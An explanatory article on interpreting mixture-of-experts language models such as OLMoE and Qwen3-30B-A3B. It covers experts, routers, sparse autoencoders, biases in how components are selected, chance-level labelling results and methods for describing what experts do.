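# Interpreting single experts, neurons and features in large sparse networks, and generalising from them

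## The parts of a large network that researchers interpret

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. The developers of a large language model choose its layout and training data, but the training process sets the billions of numbers (parameters, or weights) that determine its outputs, and nobody writes down what they are for. Researchers therefore have to study the network after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

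A large model has too many parts for anyone to study each one closely, so researchers usually pick a few, work out what those do, and draw a conclusion about the model. That last step is the doubtful one. Much of the recent argument about it concerns "experts", which are parts of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. The argument draws on three openly released models: OLMoE-1B-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba's Qwen team, and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI.

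### The residual stream and the neuron

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which in OLMoE has 2,048 entries. Every layer reads this list and adds something to it. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the update as

r(next) = r + Δr(attention) + Δr(feed-forward)

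The attention sublayer, which consists of several parallel "heads", moves information between tokens. The feed-forward sublayer works on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one part contributed to the final score. (A normalisation step before the last matrix makes the answer approximate.)

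Inside a feed-forward sublayer of the kind these models use, the input x passes through three matrices, here A, B and C:

h = Swish(Ax) ⊙ Bx, output = Ch

Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of h is a neuron. A neuron's rows in A and B are its reading side, and they determine when it is active. Its column in C is its writing side, which the layer scales by the neuron's activation and adds to the output. The two sides need not match in a way a human would find natural, so you can't infer what a neuron writes from when it is active alone.

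### Experts and the router

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters of every feed-forward sublayer. An MoE model replaces that sublayer with several feed-forward networks side by side, the experts, and adds a router, a small learned map that scores the experts for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores run. With N experts in the layer, and Eᵢ(x) as the output of expert i, the layer adds to the residual stream

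y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over i = 1, …, N

The router weight gᵢ is positive if the router selected expert i and zero otherwise. Each expert has its own A, B and C, and so its own neurons. Each layer has its own router, and expert 5 in one layer is not specially related to expert 5 in the next.

Models differ in how they turn scores into weights, which matters for anyone who wants to measure an expert's contribution. They usually use the softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides each result by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. The model in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to all 64 scores in a layer and then keeps the top eight, so the eight weights sum to less than one. Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier MoE model from Mistral described in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), keeps the top two scores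 first and applies the softmax only to those, so the two weights always sum to one. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two of them run, OLMoE's order gives weights of 0.64 and 0.24, while Mixtral's gives 0.73 and 0.27. Under OLMoE's order, a token with nearly even scores gives all its experts small weights, and the eight weights total only 0.125 if all 64 scores are equal.

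Herbst and colleagues define routing sparsity as the number of active experts divided by the number of experts in the layer, so a lower value means sparser routing. The layer and expert counts below come from Jiang and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from these counts by division and multiplication, with an MoE layer at every depth.

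| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Active per token | Routing sparsity | Experts in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0.0625 | 6,144 |

Routing sparsity is also the rate at which the average expert is active, which is one token in eight for OLMoE and one in sixteen for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Individual experts can be active much more or less often than that. Developers usually add a load-balancing term to the training objective to even out these rates. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) notes that without this term, models tend to come to rely on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained.

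Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, so a layer has 65,536, and the router selects experts containing 8,192 of them for each token. OLMo-1B, a dense model from the same institute with a residual stream of the same width, has 8,192 neurons per layer and runs them all. OLMoE therefore uses as many neurons per layer on each token as OLMo-1B, but selects them from eight times as many. OLMoE's 1,024 experts each have three 2,048 by 1,024 matrices, which together make up 6.4 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters.

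### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Early work on image and language networks often treated the single neuron as the natural unit to interpret. This caused problems because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, rather than monosemantic, responding to only one. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads have the same problem and that some representations may spread over several layers, so interpreting larger architectural units does not necessarily solve it.

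The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely present. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its activations are points on a plane, and must represent three features. Training could give the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. If one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If two are present, their readings fall to 0.5 each. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if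 the features seldom occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron takes a nonzero value for each of the three features.

Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or just useful. They also say that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on activations recorded from one place in the finished language model. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use, an activation vector a goes through an encoder and then a decoder:

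z = TopK(W(a − b) + c), â = Vz + b

The encoder matrix W maps the activation a to a longer list z, whose entries are the latents. The TopK step enforces sparsity by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries and setting the rest to zero. The decoder matrix V then rebuilds the activation from the remaining latents, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared distance between a and its reconstruction â. Without the sparsity constraint, training would be pointless because z is longer than a and could simply copy it. The constraint forces each latent to account for some recurring pattern in the activations, and researchers hope that these patterns are the model's features.

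Latents are part of the SAE, although researchers often treat them as if they were features and sometimes use the two words interchangeably. Different choices in training the SAE can produce a different list of latents from the same model's activations. OLMoE has a fixed number of experts, but whoever trains an SAE on it chooses the number of latents. The training text also affects which latents the SAE learns. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

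An SAE's latents can look very clean and still leave out a good deal of what the model computes. In an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 that Sharkey and colleagues describe, researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents. The language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Other researchers could predict much of the reconstruction error from the original activation with a linear map, so the error is not just noise.

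Experts don't have this problem, because they are parts of the model and run on real tokens. Researchers disagree about whether they are meaningful parts. Herbst and colleagues argue that sparse routing makes experts and their neurons easier to interpret, while Lasy and colleagues argue that superposition recurs at the level of the expert, with each one handling a collection of unrelated micro-domains (narrow categories of input).

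### Three meanings of "sparse"

An MoE model is sparse in that few experts run on each token. An SAE is sparse in that few of its units are nonzero on any one input, and developers can make a language model's own neurons sparser in the same way by adding a TopK step. In a network with sparse weights, most parameters are zero whatever the input, because the developers pruned them or penalised nonzero values during training.

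A model can have any of these properties without the others. OLMoE has sparse routing, but its experts use ordinary dense weight matrices, so evidence that sparse weights make a network easier to understand does not apply to it. Nearly all 1,024 neurons in a selected expert also have nonzero values, because Swish maps large negative inputs close to zero but not exactly to zero.

The word "sparse" can also mislead when it describes a model's size. Jiang and colleagues note that people commonly call an MoE model's total parameter count its "sparse" count. For Mixtral, the sparse count is 47 billion, which is larger than the 13 billion parameters active for each token.

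### What a case study of a component asks

Here, "component" means any single part of a network that a researcher studies as a unit: a neuron, a latent, an attention head or an expert. (Herbst and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an expert or a whole dense feed-forward sublayer.) A component case study examines one component, or a handful, and tries to establish what each does. Researchers may want to learn what the component responds to, what it causes, or what it shows about unexamined components.

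Even in simple cases, what a component responds to can be a poor guide to what it causes. Suppose a researcher finds that most of the tokens the router sends to some expert are closing brackets. This shows when the expert runs, but not what it contributes. As Herbst and colleagues point out, selection gives an expert only the opportunity to contribute, and its output may be close to zero. A researcher could also make the reverse mistake of dismissing an expert because its output barely changes the score of any next token directly, even though a later layer depends on that output. Sharkey and colleagues call these two kinds of influence the direct and the indirect effect. Measuring the indirect effect takes an intervention, in which the researcher changes or removes the component's output and runs the rest of the model to see what happens.

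Studying one expert, however carefully, cannot settle the question about unexamined components. The answer depends on how the researcher chose that expert and how much the others resemble it. Biologists face a similar problem when they extend results from fruit flies and mice to other species, but they can draw on shared ancestry. According to Sharkey and colleagues, interpretability researchers have not agreed on which networks should serve as their model organisms. The review's criteria include open release, low cost, a repeatable training process on open data, several copies trained from different random seeds, and similarity to a broad range of systems. OLMoE meets several of these criteria, since Muennighoff and colleagues released its weights, data, code, logs and a checkpoint for every 5,000 training steps.

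Studying 100 experts by hand is a lot of work, but by the counts in the table it covers only about 10 per cent of the experts in OLMoE and 1.6 per cent of those in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The experts in these models also act in combination, since every MoE update is a weighted sum of eight experts' outputs. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight experts from 64, and 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight from 128. The router probably uses only a small fraction of these, but describing each expert by itself would still not explain what the combinations do.

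Both models are also small by current standards. Mistral (2026) lists its Mistral Large 4, released in preview in October 2026, at 1.05 trillion parameters, about 150 times the size of OLMoE and 35 times the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Mistral says 52 billion of these are active per token, while Gerke, in *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*, a German news report on the preview, gives about 49 billion. Either way, roughly 5 per cent of the parameters are active, against 19 per cent in OLMoE. These percentages include attention and some other parts that run on every token whatever the router does, so OLMoE's 19 per cent is higher than its routing sparsity of 0.125.

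## How components are chosen and how the choice biases the result

The findings of a case study depend partly on its selection rule, the procedure used to pick the components. Researchers commonly pick the components that look easiest to understand, the most active ones, the ones with the largest effect on the output, the ones that best match a given concept, a random sample, or every component in a layer. Each rule can mislead in a different way, and a single paper often uses several for different parts of its argument.

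### Six selection rules

The easiest way to choose components is to look through many and keep the ones that make sense. In layer 15 of OLMoE, for example, Herbst and colleagues describe expert 17 as closing brackets in LaTeX, a markup language for mathematical text. They tested this description with a scorer, a language model that had to work out from the description alone which texts had activated the expert, and it made no mistakes. They describe expert 10 in the same layer as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, but the scorer recognised only one in ten of the texts that had activated it, because most of them involved ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". A reader who saw only expert 17 would probably think that each expert in layer 15 has a clear, narrow function.

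Choosing components because they are easy to interpret therefore tends to make the average component seem easier to interpret than it is. Lasy and colleagues studied experts across that same layer. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE latents that best predict when it is active and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single theme would have one group. The average was 10.8 groups per expert in OLMoE and 11.3 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b, although the latents for one expert were still more alike than an arbitrary collection.

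A researcher can instead pick whatever is most active, such as the experts to which the router sends the most tokens of computer code. But a busy component may be doing something general, and activity is a poor measure of contribution. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, looked at the words that the router sends to expert 72 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the most prominent were "the", "and", "of" and other function words. To find out what the expert adds, they trained an SAE on the layer's output. That output is a weighted sum of eight experts' outputs, so they could split the value of any active latent exactly between the experts:

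zᵢ = Σ gⱼ (wᵢ · Eⱼ(x)) + cᵢ, summed over the eight selected experts j

Here wᵢ is the encoder's row for latent i, and cᵢ is a learned constant. The latents that expert 72 mainly drives concern either exercise and health or algorithms. One of these latents is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, which would appear as a bare symbol in a list of routed words.

Any ranking of this kind also depends on the text the researcher runs through the model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares sets of neurons selected in Qwen3-30B-A3B on different samples. Sets from two samples in the same domain overlapped by 54 to 72 per cent, depending on the fraction of neurons selected, while sets from different domains overlapped by only 9 to 24 per cent.

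Picking the components with the largest effect on the output comes closer to answering what most researchers want to know. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply this rule to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximate the model's neurons with 30 million learned features, which are similar to SAE latents. They then trace how the features affect one another on a single prompt and drop those that contribute little to the answer. The rule's weakness is that an effect depends on where and when it is measured. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing them there changed the final word, but suppressing them at any other token had no effect. A researcher who had measured only at the other tokens would have discarded these features.

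Redundancy causes a related error. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model reached "basketball" both through features specific to Jordan and through a general pathway that promotes the names of sports. If two pathways support the same answer, removing either one may change little, so a rule that selects components by the effect of removing them one at a time could miss both.

Under the concept-matching rule, the researcher starts with a human concept and looks for the component that tracks it best. A well-known example is the sentiment neuron, which Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 in a network trained to predict text. Its activity follows whether a passage is positive or negative. Another is the set of multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 in the image-and-text model CLIP. However, the network may not depend on the component that matches a concept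 well. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron and found that the network could still detect and label sentiment almost as well as before (cited in Leavitt and Morcos, 2020, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*). The best match also improves with the number of candidates, which matters when researchers keep the best probe for each concept. Zhuo and colleagues also object that someone who fixes the categories in advance can only learn whether the model fits those categories.

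Choosing components at random keeps the researcher's preferences out of the selection. Herbst and colleagues drew ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers and wrote 20 test sentences for each expert, to check whether it promoted the words its description implied. The main risk is that a small sample misses rare kinds of component. If three of the 64 experts in a layer are unusual, ten random draws will miss all three about 60 per cent of the time. The sample was random only within the three layers, so it supports estimates for those layers but not for the whole model.

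A census covers every component in a layer, so in practice software has to describe them. Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 latents for each of the 128 experts in layer 30 and had GPT-5.5 explain each latent. The same model then named each expert from the most frequent words in the explanations of its latents. A procedure like this gives every expert a label, whether or not a good one exists. For example, GPT-5.5 named Expert 72 "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", which may be accurate but hardly describes a single function.

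A census can also reintroduce hand-picking when researchers choose what to measure. Zhuo and colleagues give the share of latents that fit an expert's theme for only four of the 128 experts: 86.7 per cent for Java, 78.6 for front-end web development, 78.1 for geometry, and 59.1 for arithmetic and polynomials. The same themes fit between 1.9 and 6.7 per cent of latents sampled from the other experts, so these four clearly specialise, but their figures can't be assumed to hold for the other 124. Zhuo and colleagues also chose the layer, which holds about 2 per cent of the model's experts.

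### How many descriptions look good by luck

Anyone who tries enough components will find some that look well described by chance. Suppose a researcher gives each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts a meaningless label and tests each label on 20 examples, ten that activated the expert and ten that did not. The label is no help, so the scorer has an even chance of being right on each example. The chance of getting 15 or more right is

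(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0207

The numbers in the bracket count the ways of getting exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. Across 1,024 experts, about 21 labels should score at least 75 per cent by chance, and the chance that at least one gets 17 or more right is 73 per cent. The researcher could publish these 21 experts with their real scores, and every number in the paper would be correct.

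The remedy is to test the 21 again on fresh examples, because rescoring the old ones would repeat the same lucky results. About 2.1 per cent of the 21 will pass by luck a second time, which is about 0.4 on average. A label that really let the scorer answer 80 per cent of examples correctly would pass each round about four times in five.

This sort of luck can't explain the overall result in Herbst and colleagues, who also used ten examples of each kind. Most of their experts had F1 scores above 0.8 (F1 combines the share of the scorer's positive answers that were right with the share of real cases it found), whereas meaningless labels would do well only a few times in a hundred. Luck can still affect which experts look best. Herbst and colleagues labelled all 512 experts in eight layers of OLMoE. If the scorer had been right 90 per cent of the time on every expert, about 62 would still have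 had a perfect score. So the LaTeX expert's perfect score is weak evidence that its description is better than one that scored 18 out of 20.

The problem is worse for studies of circuits, which are groups of components that work together, because a network has far more groups than components. Some AI safety researchers have criticised circuit studies on this ground. Someone who searches a network until they find neurons whose connections suggest an explanation, without correcting for the groups they passed over, has a good hypothesis that still needs to be tested. Judging methods by their best examples also leads researchers to develop methods that work well in the best case, but checking a model for dangerous behaviour requires methods that work in the average or worst case.

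### From interpretable components to an interpretable model

Authors rarely spell out the step from "these components are interpretable" to "the model is interpretable". It needs something like four premises:

1. The description of each studied component covers what that component does.
2. Each studied component is responsible for a definite part of the model's behaviour.
3. The components that nobody studied resemble the studied ones.
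4. Anyone who understands every component separately understands the model.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on single neurons encourages people to assume versions of the first three without testing them. Their example against the first, which comes from Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to images of random static. A method that computes the "ideal" image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most strongly. They also mention a control experiment on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a network. Many methods produced nearly the same map after the experimenters randomised the network's weights.

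The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers whose neurons were more selective for particular classes generalised no better, and sometimes worse. Leavitt and Morcos later penalised class selectivity during training and found that networks mostly did not need it. However, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features hurt language networks more than removing less selective ones. Removing one neuron at a time is a limited test, because other neurons may carry the same information and because the network learned its weights with that neuron in place. Most of these results concern image classes in older networks, and I don't think they show that the second premise is generally false, but they do show that a researcher has to check it for each component.

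The selection rule matters most for the third premise. If a researcher picked components because they were legible, the unstudied ones include all those the researcher looked at and passed over, which is a specific reason to expect them to be different. A random sample would support the premise much better. The fourth premise would be doubtful even if every component had been studied, because experts act in combination.

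Leavitt and Morcos recommend replacing claims that something exists with predictions that could turn out wrong. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is a weak hypothesis, since some selective neurons might turn up by chance or be irrelevant to the output. They suggest a stronger hypothesis, that removing neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on round objects, and that removing the more selective ones lowers it more. The researcher should then compare this drop with the drop from removing a "curve" direction spread over many neurons. If removing the direction lowers accuracy more, the network relies more on the distributed representation than on the single neurons.

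### What a hand-picked case can prove

Hand-picking does much less harm when the question is whether something exists. If a sceptic claims that no neuron in a trained image network tracks a property people can describe, one well-tested counterexample refutes the claim, however the researcher found it.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in a single layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They chose these neurons partly for convenience, since curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. They distinguished four claims about the neurons: that they respond to curves and not to something that accompanies curves, that they do so across many sizes, colours and textures, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover every orientation.

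The researchers tested in several ways whether these neurons detect curves. When they computed images to activate the neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves every time, even when they also optimised for variety. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it, and his categories separated cleanly by activation. Many of the images that activated this neuron most were clocks, so the top examples alone might have suggested a clock detector. The researchers traced the activation back to the previous layer and found that the curves were responsible. They also rotated natural images, and as one neuron's response faded, the next one's rose. When they drew artificial curves, some produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average.

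The claim that the neurons have no second function looks weakest. The neuron studied by hand is active in 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and clear curves make up a small part of those. When the researchers weighted cases by activation strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they did find faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the curve-detection algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network.

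Any of these tests could have contradicted the curve hypothesis, and luck in choosing the neurons probably doesn't explain why they passed all of them. The existence claim therefore seems safe, but it gives little support to the premise that other neurons are similar. The researchers accept that not every neuron is meaningful. They had expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months.

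Choosing components because they are easy to interpret can also make researchers too pessimistic about the ones they leave out. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features, so a neuron that makes no sense alone may still make sense as part of a group.

### What authors disclose and what to ask for

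Most readers cannot repeat the search that led to a case study, so they depend on the researchers' account of it. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually direct in theirs, writing that their method provides "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they note that this is hard to quantify precisely. They describe their examples as success cases, as "existence proofs", and as a "biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. In their study of rhyming poems, they report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

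To limit bias, they also fixed the labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of their interventions, and tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing the case studies. If they had validated first, they could have dropped the cases that failed, which would have made the method look more reliable than it is. Neither precaution helps with the three-quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying insight. Those prompts may well involve different or more complicated mechanisms, so findings from the published cases may not apply to them.

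Any component study should report its selection rule, the number of components tried, and the failures. The rule should cover the choice of layers and text as well as the choice of components. Zhuo and colleagues, for instance, say they picked three layers to represent different depths and used their own text collection because Qwen has not published its training mixture. Readers need the number tried to judge how much of the result could be luck. Twenty-one good labels out of 1,024 are what meaningless labels would produce, while 21 out of 25 would be very hard to get by chance.

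Failures show how a method goes wrong, which successes alone can't. Herbst and colleagues published all their labels and analysed five that failed, with F1 scores from 0.18 to 0.46. In most of the five, the language model's description was too narrow because it was based on a few striking examples. One expert was described as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 texts, although the expert also completed ordinary words, file paths and web addresses. Some descriptions that passed may have the same fault in a milder form. Herbst and colleagues chose these five for their unusually low scores, so the examples show how descriptions can fail but not how often. Judging how often requires the scores of all the experts tested, which they also plot.

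## How researchers describe what one component does

Researchers produce most descriptions of a neuron or a latent in the same way. They run a large body of text through the model, record the component's activation on every token, collect the ten or twenty passages where the activation is highest, and look for what those passages have in common. Either a person or a language model can do this last step, and researchers call a language model used this way the explainer.

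This method takes little work and often produces a convincing short description, but the passages that activate a component most can be misleading even when the component is simple. The method is harder to apply to an expert, because an expert outputs a list of 2,048 numbers and it isn't obvious what "highest activation" should mean for a list.

### The BERT illusion

The best-known warning about top examples concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer uses to represent the whole sentence. They call each number a neuron, although it is closer to an entry of the residual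 stream than to a neuron inside a feed-forward sublayer.

Neuron 221 seemed to respond to a different pattern in each of three collections of text. In the Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences all began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new stadium for Everton. In the novels, they were about people pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear and apparently well-supported description that would not have fit the other two.

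The same thing happened with other neurons. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that came from the top of a neuron's range, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so they weren't just seeing patterns everywhere. But a typical neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The researchers also tried random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers, and the annotators found patterns in 27 of 33. If an arbitrary mixture looks as meaningful as a neuron, a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is poor evidence that the neuron stands for anything.

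Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of the illusion to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be close together and can share a pattern that the direction itself doesn't represent. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the pattern at the end of the same direction can differ from one collection to another. Unusual sentences strengthen the illusion. The 1 per cent of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest accounted for 48 per cent of all top-ten places, though the illusion persisted without them. Some of it also came from the annotators, who differed in how many patterns they reported, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per direction.

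The researchers also sorted the sentences into five equal bands by activation and counted how often particular words appeared in each band. "Quick", for example, became steadily rarer among the Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Five counts in random order rise or fall steadily only 2 times in 120, or 1.7 per cent. Within a single collection, the counts rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neuron and word. For 1.9 per cent of pairs they did so in all four collections, where chance would give almost none. So some directions do track something general, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find it. A neuron that responds to ten concepts might have one sentence about each in its top ten, and an annotator would see no pattern.

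### Sampling across the whole range

The natural remedy is to show the explainer moderate and weak activations as well as the strongest ones. Cammarata took this approach when hand-sorting images for a curve detector. Other methods skip the examples. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) mentions work that treats a neuron's activation as a prediction of whether a concept is present and measures how accurate the prediction is. This method uses every activation, but the researcher has to supply the concept.

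Zhuo and colleagues give their explainer the five strongest contexts for each latent and five drawn at random from the rest. They found that the strongest contexts were often very similar, which biased the explainer towards the literal wording they shared.

A random draw does not cover the range evenly, though. If nine in ten of a latent's activations fall in the lower half of its range, five random contexts will all come from that half 59 per cent of the time. The explainer will then see the extremes and the weak cases but nothing in between. Drawing a fixed number of contexts from each band of activation would avoid this, but it would not help with a narrow collection of text. A researcher who had sampled neuron 221 at every level, but only on Quora, would still have seen only questions, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on several datasets.

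### What "active" means for an expert

A neuron's activation is a single number, so at least there is no doubt about how to rank texts by it. An expert has a router weight and an output, and the output has both a length and a direction. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.) A researcher could call an expert active when

- the router selects it, or gives it a large weight g;
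- its weighted output is long, so that g‖E(x)‖ is large;
- its weighted output points in some direction of interest w, so that g(w · E(x)) is large.

Suppose experts A and B both run on a token, and let w be the unit vector an SAE uses to read some latent.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Router weight | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Output length | 0.5 | 4 |
| Weighted output length | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Projection on the latent's direction | 0.45 | 0.1 |
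| Weighted projection | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Share of the latent's activation | 93% | 7% |

Which expert is "more active" depends on what the researcher wants to know. A's router weight is three times B's, but B's weighted output is much longer, because its output before weighting is eight times as long as A's. Almost none of B's output points along w, whereas A's is nearly parallel to it, so A supplies 0.27 of the 0.29 that the two experts add to this latent. B presumably contributes more to other latents.

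The choice matters just as much when a researcher ranks texts for a single expert. If the two columns described one expert on two different tokens, ranking by router weight would put the first token on top, while ranking by output length would put the second there. An explainer might describe the expert quite differently depending on which list it was given.

Adding up the activations of an expert's neurons does not solve this problem. If two neurons have equally large activations but equal and opposite output weights, the total activation is large while their combined output is zero.

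### Ranking texts by the size of the output

Herbst and colleagues select examples by weighted output length. They argue that a component can influence the prediction only through what it adds to the residual stream, so the examples to study are those where it adds the most.

1. Take one random snippet of 32 tokens from each document in a large public text collection, until there are 2 million tokens.
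2. For each expert, compute g‖E(x)‖ on every token that the router sends to it, and give each snippet the score of its highest token.
3. Keep the expert's 40 best snippets and pick 20 of them at random for the explainer. Hold back the others for testing.
4. Mark the tokens in each snippet that went to the expert, and list up to five of the highest-scoring ones with the three next tokens that the expert's output promotes most.
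5. Ask the explainer, which is Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for a single sentence of 3 to 12 words about the expert's role.

To find the promoted tokens in the fourth step, they multiply the expert's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn the residual stream into next-token scores, skipping any later layers. Researchers call this the logit lens. The explainer then has evidence about both what the expert writes and when it runs.

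The tokens an expert promotes can be decisive evidence of what it does. Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE promotes "raid", "spell", "dungeon" and abbreviations from the rules of role-playing games. It seems to run on ordinary words in texts about such games, at points where a technical term is likely to follow. The router sends it mostly connective words such as "and", "of" and "into", so a list of its inputs alone would suggest an expert in grammar.

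Promoted tokens can also mislead. The logit lens is noisy in early layers, as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge, because the residual stream there is still far from the form that the model converts into a next-token prediction. In layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 76 promoted almost only Chinese tokens, even on English text. The explainer described it as handling connectives in "philosophical, legal, or logical propositions and laws", apparently because a few snippets mentioned Socrates and Murphy's law. The expert actually runs on explanations and causal reasoning about any subject, and the researchers suspect the Chinese tokens contributed to the poor label.

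Like all top-example methods, the pipeline doesn't show what an expert does when its output is of ordinary size, and this weakness is quite pronounced here. Two million tokens make 62,500 snippets, so the top 40 are about one in 1,560. The average OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000 of those tokens, but the explainer reads only 20 snippets, or 640 tokens in total. It would be easy to repeat the exercise with snippets from each band of output size, which would show whether the labels still fit when the output is smaller.

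Asking for one short sentence further restricts the explainer. The prompt tells it to find a pattern shared by all the examples, which is sensible if one exists. If an expert has four unrelated uses, the explainer must either describe only the most common one or give a vague description.

Length also ignores direction. If two experts wrote long but opposite outputs on the same token, both would count as highly active, even though their outputs would cancel in the residual stream. I don't expect perfect cancellation to be common, but partial cancellation could be, and this measure can't detect it.

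### Finding the latents that predict routing

Lasy and colleagues ask why the router selects a given expert. In their method, RouterInterp, they apply a sparse autoencoder to the residual stream entering the layer and look for the latents that push the router towards each expert.

The method calculates an expert's routing margin, which is its score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts, where k is the number of experts the router selects. The expert runs when its margin is positive. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two of them run, their margins are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The margin is more useful than a record of whether the expert ran because it also shows how close the decision was.

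The next step is to estimate how much each latent adds to the margin m:

effect = z (d · ∇m)

Here z is the latent's activation and d is its column in the SAE's decoder, the direction the latent represents. The gradient ∇m gives the change in the margin for a small change in each entry of the residual stream. The product estimates how far the margin would fall if the latent were absent, assuming the margin is a linear function of the activation. The estimate ignores the SAE's reconstruction error and the chance that a different expert would set the threshold without the latent.

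A latent that is active on nearly every token could have a large effect without being specific to one expert. The method therefore keeps only positive effects and scores each latent by its average effect on tokens routed to the expert minus its average effect on other tokens. A latent that adds 0.5 to the margin in both cases scores zero, while one that adds 0.3 on the expert's tokens and 0.05 elsewhere scores 0.25. Lasy and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules, one based on how much more active the latent was on the expert's tokens and the other on how closely its direction matched the router's weights. Latents chosen by their effect on the margin predicted routing best.

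The researchers then assign each latent to at most one expert, generally the one for which it scores highest, and keep the best 45 for each expert. For each of these latents, they collect passages where it is active, including some where the token went to the expert and some where it went elsewhere. Suppose a latent is active on opening brackets, and the router selects the expert only when the bracket follows a function name in code. Someone who saw only the routed passages might conclude that the expert handles brackets in general, but comparing them with the unrouted passages makes the function names easier to notice.

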